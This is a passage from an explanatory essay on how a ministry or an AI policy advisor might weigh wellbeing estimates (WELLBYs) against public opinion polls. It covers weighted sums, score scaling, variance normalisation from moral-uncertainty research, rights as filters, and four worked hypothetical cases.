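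The wording of the aim can settle the choice between therapy and the rebate. If the aim is to make residents' lives go better, therapy is the better choice because it has the higher WELLBY estimate. If the aim is to give every resident an equal share, only the rebate qualifies, whatever the WELLBY estimates are. The poll doesn't show which aim residents have, because the 65% only chose a programme. The ministry would need to ask about the aim separately.

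Whoever writes the question has a lot of power. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public in 2010 and 2011 what mattered to them, people could tick categories that experts had chosen or describe wellbeing in their own words. According to research cited by Fabian and colleagues, the office almost entirely overlooked the written answers.

Facts and values are hard to separate even after the aim is fixed. Compulsory and voluntary therapy might both reduce depression, but residents could reasonably care which one the ministry uses. An advisor can therefore ask the public which means are unacceptable as well as which aims to pursue.

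### A weighted sum in practice

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a weighted sum to choose policies against three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the policies and rated how far they agreed with each one and how high a priority it was. The research team, which included experts in law and journalism, rated the costs. A language model rewrote short stories about each harm as if a set of policies were in force, and a model tuned to imitate the public's ratings scored how serious and widespread the harm was before and after. The formula was:

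Score = (α × reduction in harm) − (β × cost) + (γ × public priority)

For political manipulation alone, 31 possible policies can be combined in more than two billion ways, so the researchers used a search method that keeps and recombines the best sets it has found. They repeated the search with different weights. These are some of the averages across the three harms, with severity measured on a five-point scale:

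| Weight on harm, cost and public priority | Policies chosen | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| About a third each | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

The weights therefore determined whether one policy was recommended or eleven. An official who saw only the final list would not know how much it depended on them.

The reduction in harm is also weaker evidence than a WELLBY estimate from a trial. It is based on a model's imitation of what people would think of a story, so it is closer to a predicted preference than to measured wellbeing. The model's severity ratings correlated well with average human ratings (0.79), but individual people agreed very little with one another in the earlier data used to develop the model. Barnett and colleagues present the results as a starting point for discussion and say they should never replace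 decision makers.

### How the scaling changes the answer

A weighted sum of WELLBYs and public support has to combine two different units. If the advisor simply added WELLBYs to percentage points, the larger WELLBY numbers would dominate the result. Therapy leads by 2,200 WELLBYs and trails by 30 percentage points, so it would win whenever wellbeing had a weight above about 0.013.

A common solution is to give the best option on each measure a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Therapy then scores 1 for wellbeing and 0 for support, and the rebate scores the reverse. If *w* is the weight on wellbeing and 1 − *w* the weight on support, the totals are:

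Therapy: *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0 = *w*

Rebate: *w* × 0 + (1 − *w*) × 1 = 1 − *w*

Therapy wins when *w* is above 0.50.

The advisor could instead express each score as a share of the total for that measure. Therapy has 3,200 of the 4,200 WELLBYs, or 0.762, and the rebate has 0.238. Their shares of support are 0.35 and 0.65. Therapy wins when:

0.762*w* + 0.35(1 − *w*) > 0.238*w* + 0.65(1 − *w*)

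This is true when *w* is above about 0.36. A ministry that set *w* at 0.4 would therefore fund the rebate under best-to-worst scaling and therapy under shares, even with the same evidence and stated priorities.

Another problem with best-to-worst scaling is that it ignores the size of the gap when there are only two options. Therapy would score 1 and the rebate 0 even if therapy's lead were 2 WELLBYs instead of 2,200. The option with higher wellbeing therefore always wins if wellbeing's weight is above a half, and the more popular option always wins if it is below.

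### Giving each measure an equal say

Philosophers face the same problem in work on *moral uncertainty*, or how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. One approach is to multiply each theory's score for an option by your confidence in the theory, then add up the results. But this requires a common scale, and moral theories don't come with one.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, propose *variance normalisation*. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The aim is for two theories in which you have equal confidence to have equal influence on what you do. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a government could use the method to weigh wellbeing against the environment. Weighing wellbeing against public support would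 be a similar extension.

There are two main arguments for variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance. The first is that a theory that scored every option the same would have no influence, so a theory's influence can be measured by how far its scores are from being all equal. With the ordinary geometric measure of distance, theories have equal influence when their scores have the same variance. The second argument treats influence as something like voting power. Under certain assumptions, variance normalisation is the only method in which a tiny increase in your confidence in a theory improves your expected decision by the same amount for every theory, judged by that theory's own standards.

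The first argument depends on how one measures distance, and a different measure supports best-to-worst scaling. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject that scaling partly because of an example in which Sophie is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The worst possible outcome under the utilitarian theory is ten billion lives of agony. If she applies best-to-worst scaling to all possible acts, a lie counts as badly under the second theory as those ten billion lives do under the first, so she would have to tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family.

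With only two programmes, variance normalisation gives the same answer as best-to-worst scaling, so therapy again needs a weight above 0.50. The methods come apart when the shortlist grows. Suppose the ministry adds playgrounds that would produce 1,000 WELLBYs, and a new poll lets residents support as many programmes as they like. Support is 35% for therapy, 65% for the rebate and 50% for playgrounds. Playgrounds produce no more WELLBYs than the rebate and have less support, so no weight could make them the best option. But adding them changes the weight that therapy needs to win:

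| Scaling | Two programmes | Playgrounds added | Two identical playground schemes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best is 1, worst is 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share of the total | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Equal variance | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Best-to-worst scaling is safe here only because playgrounds are never the sole worst option. If they produced no WELLBYs, the figure it gives would rise to 0.59. An official who wanted the rebate could therefore help it by adding hopeless schemes to the shortlist. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, notes that this can't be fully avoided, because any method that never picks an option everyone considers worse than another, and never lets one party dictate the result, can be swayed by irrelevant options and by lying.

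Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a more serious problem for methods that rescale scores separately for each decision. A version of it can arise between two offices of one ministry. The north office gives wellbeing a weight of 0.6 and the south office gives public support a weight of 0.6. Each has to choose between a bold plan and a moderate one, which the ministry scores like this:

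| | Wellbeing | Support |
|---|---|---|
| North, bold plan | 5 | 1 |
| North, moderate plan | 4 | 4 |
| South, bold plan | 1 | 5 |
| South, moderate plan | 4 | 4 |

Rescaling makes every gap the same size, so each office picks its bold plan, which scores higher on the measure that office favours. Together the bold plans score 6 for wellbeing and 6 for support, while the moderate plans would have scored 8 for each.

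Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a *broad* version of their method, which sets the scale once, across all the decisions someone might face. This lets some decisions matter more for one theory than for another. Suppose scores in the ministry's past decisions typically varied by 500 WELLBYs and by 20 percentage points of support. Therapy's lead of 2,200 WELLBYs then equals 4.4 units, and the rebate's lead of 30 points equals 1.5. The method favors therapy when wellbeing's weight is above about 0.25.

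Under the broad version, philosophers must decide which possible decisions to count and how likely each one is. Gustafsson considers the proposed answer ad hoc, and points out that without it the variance is undefined for theories that put no limit on how good an outcome can be. A ministry has an easier task because it can use a finite list of real decisions, but it would still have to choose the list. Ten years of hospital budgets would give a different scale from ten years of road schemes, so it would be sensible to fix the list before anyone knows which programmes will compete.

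A ballot usually shows which option someone prefers but not by how much. In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney discusses a similar problem, which is how to combine moral theories that only rank options with theories that also assign them numbers. One solution assigns numbers to the rankings, another discards the numbers from the other theories, and a third combines the theories in several stages. He tentatively favours the third but finds notable drawbacks in all of them. Treating 65% support as a quantity like 1,000 WELLBYs is an example of the first solution, and the 65% doesn't measure how strongly anyone cares.

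Even with a perfect scale for comparing wellbeing and preference, a ministry would have to decide how much weight to give each. Equal say works if the ministry trusts both measures equally, but it doesn't determine how much to trust each one.

### Reporting both rankings

An advisor can avoid choosing a weight by giving the minister both rankings instead of combining them. It could still drop playgrounds, which rank below the rebate on both measures, and investigate why the rankings disagree by checking for factual mistakes, mistaken forecasts, other values and concern for others. This is similar to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of an assistant that helps people choose without optimising on their behalf.

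The strongest objection is that the minister still applies a weight privately, and she can apply a different one next time. She might fund therapy this year because of the wellbeing estimates and a rebate before an election because of the polls. Barnett and colleagues chose to set weights in advance for this reason. Other methods show the user a range of good options and let the user pick afterwards. A ministry could get much of the benefit of both approaches by having the advisor report the *threshold*, the weight at which the recommendation changes. A minister who funds therapy would then have to defend giving wellbeing at least that much weight.

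### Rights as limits on both measures

None of the five rules protects rights by itself. Fabian and colleagues object that, in the usual argument for wellbeing policy, freedom matters only because it makes people happy, so a government has no reason to respect freedom when it doesn't. A majority can disregard other people's freedom just as easily.

Adding rights to the weighted sum as a third measure would not solve this. If rights had a low weight, a large enough gain in wellbeing or support would outweigh any right. Under certain scalings, a right could outweigh everything else, as the rule against lying does for Sophie. A ministry can avoid both results by removing options that violate rights before it scores the rest.

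Barnett and colleagues recommend filtering out options that are unlawful or technically impossible. When they gave cost no weight, which switched off the filter, the search selected policies that their experts had ruled out. In one run on media sensationalism, these made up 4 of the 12 policies selected, including a ban on using AI to misrepresent facts, which would threaten free speech. Their system let a single expert veto a policy, which is cautious but gives a lot of power to one person who may be wrong.

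Therapy and the rebate would both pass a filter based on existing law, but a longer list of rights could decide between them by itself. An advisor should take its limits from legislation and the courts, because if it could invent rights, it could reject any option it ranked low.

### Four hard cases

All the figures in these cases are invented.

**A majority is wrong about the facts.** A council can replace the traffic lights at a dangerous junction with a roundabout. Good evidence shows that this would prevent injuries, but 60% of residents want to keep the lights because they think roundabouts cause more crashes. Ranking by wellbeing favours the roundabout, ranking by support favours the lights, and the weighted sum could favour either. If residents want fewer injuries, letting them set the aim also leads to the roundabout, without dismissing what they want.

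The best response under any rule is to show a random sample of residents the crash figures and ask again. If only 42% still want the lights, the council has good reason to think the original majority depended on the mistake. If 60% still do, they may have another reason, such as making it easier for blind neighbours to cross.

Letting a model estimate what informed residents would say would be quicker, but the trustee experiment by Fulay and colleagues left open whether such estimates reflect the evidence or just the model's default. Cooper and colleagues warn that it is bold to claim a statistical model measures voters' preferences better than the voters' own reports do. Asking a real sample of residents avoids that claim.

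**A majority wants something that harms a small, badly-off group.** Seventy per cent of a city's residents want to close a hostel for 200 homeless people. Closing it would lower the hostel residents' life satisfaction by 1.5 points for a year and raise that of 20,000 neighbours by 0.02 points. The loss is 300 WELLBYs and the gain is 400, so the wellbeing and preference rankings both favour closure. Because they agree, no weighting or scaling of the two can change the result. An advisor that reported both rankings would have no disagreement to explain, and its memo could make the closure look uncontroversial. Letting the public set the aim would help only if the public chose one that included the hostel's residents.

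Counting points unequally could change the result. The hostel should stay open if a point of life satisfaction for its residents counts more than 1.33 times as much as a point for their neighbours. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, the typical participant, choosing for society, gave a step down from the middle life about six times the weight of a step up. The researchers also scaled everyone's answers by standard deviation to give them equal say, and found that the typical participant's influence then went mostly towards keeping people out of the lowest states. But if there were 200,000 neighbours, even the sixfold weighting would favour closure. Only a limit that applies regardless of the totals, such as a legal duty to provide somewhere else to sleep, reliably protects the residents.

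**A people knowingly accepts lower satisfaction.** The islanders described earlier keep schools in their own language although this lowers their total wellbeing by 200 WELLBYs a year. Suppose 80% of them support the schools and 20% want to switch. Ranking by wellbeing would end the schools, but ranking by support would keep them. If the islanders decide to preserve their language, the wellbeing estimates could help them do it with less harm to their children's job prospects.

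The weighted sum works better here when scores are scaled across many decisions. If they are scaled for this decision alone, any weight on wellbeing above 0.50 would close the schools. With the typical variation used above, 200 WELLBYs is worth 0.4 units and a lead of 60 percentage points is worth 3, so closing the schools would require a weight on wellbeing of about 0.88. A ministry that gave both measures equal weight would then fund therapy over the rebate and keep the islanders' schools open.

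Overriding the islanders is hardest to justify by citing the evidence, because they have read it. If they see the language as part of their own good, pragmatic subjectivism supports keeping the schools. Reporting both rankings also works well, because the reason for the disagreement is clear and the islanders can state it themselves.

**The people affected have no vote.** A town can either resurface its roads or replace its lead water pipes, which can harm children's development. New roads would raise the life satisfaction of 50,000 adults by 0.02 points for five years. New pipes would raise the life satisfaction of 2,000 children by 0.1 points for sixty years. Seventy per cent of voters prefer the roads.

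At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the pipes produce about 8,000 WELLBYs and the roads about 4,850. But if the analyst counts only the first ten years, the pipes produce about 1,870. They overtake the roads only if the analysis covers about thirty years. The life satisfaction question also doesn't suit young children, so an advisor that used only survey data might give them no score.

Wellbeing estimates have their clearest advantage when a policy affects children and people not yet born, even though the estimates are weak. Ranking by wellbeing can count these groups if someone makes an estimate for them, while ranking by support counts them only through parents and other voters who care about them. A model could predict what future residents would want, but nobody could check its answer. The weighted sum reduces these groups' influence in proportion to the weight it gives to support, and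 letting the public set the aim leaves that choice to people who are alive and old enough to vote. A report of both rankings should list everyone missing from either.

### When to favour each kind of evidence

Every memo that compares wellbeing with preference should state the weight, who chose it, how the advisor scaled the scores, and the threshold at which the recommendation changes. It should list the options the advisor removed and explain why. It should also say how many real people answered the poll, whether a model simulated any of the answers, and whether respondents had discussed the options with an AI system first.

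Some conditions call for more:

| Condition | Evidence to favour | Strongest objection | What the memo should also disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public opinion rests on a factual mistake | Wellbeing estimates, until people have seen the facts and answered again | Officials can call any disagreement a mistake | The mistaken belief, the evidence against it and how informed people answered |
| Trials have measured the effect on similar people | Wellbeing estimates | A trial can't show that life satisfaction is the right goal | Who took part, how long the effect lasted and the switching value |
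| Effects fall on children or future people | Wellbeing estimates | These are the people whose wellbeing is hardest to estimate | The time horizon, the discount rate and anyone left out |
| Studies disagree widely about the effect | Expressed preference | The public may know even less than the researchers | The ranking under each credible estimate |
| Informed people knowingly accept lower satisfaction | Expressed preference | Children and dissenters also bear the cost | Evidence that people understood the cost, and the views of those who object |
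| The dispute is about what is fair | Deliberated preference | The few who deliberate may come to differ from everyone else | How organisers chose the participants, and who wrote their briefing |
| The law provides for a binding vote | The vote | The winning option may do less good | The legal status of the vote, and the estimated cost of following it |
| Both rankings favour harming a small group | Neither, until the option has passed a test of rights | Officials or judges can stretch rights to block policies they dislike | The legal basis for the limit, and separate results for that group |
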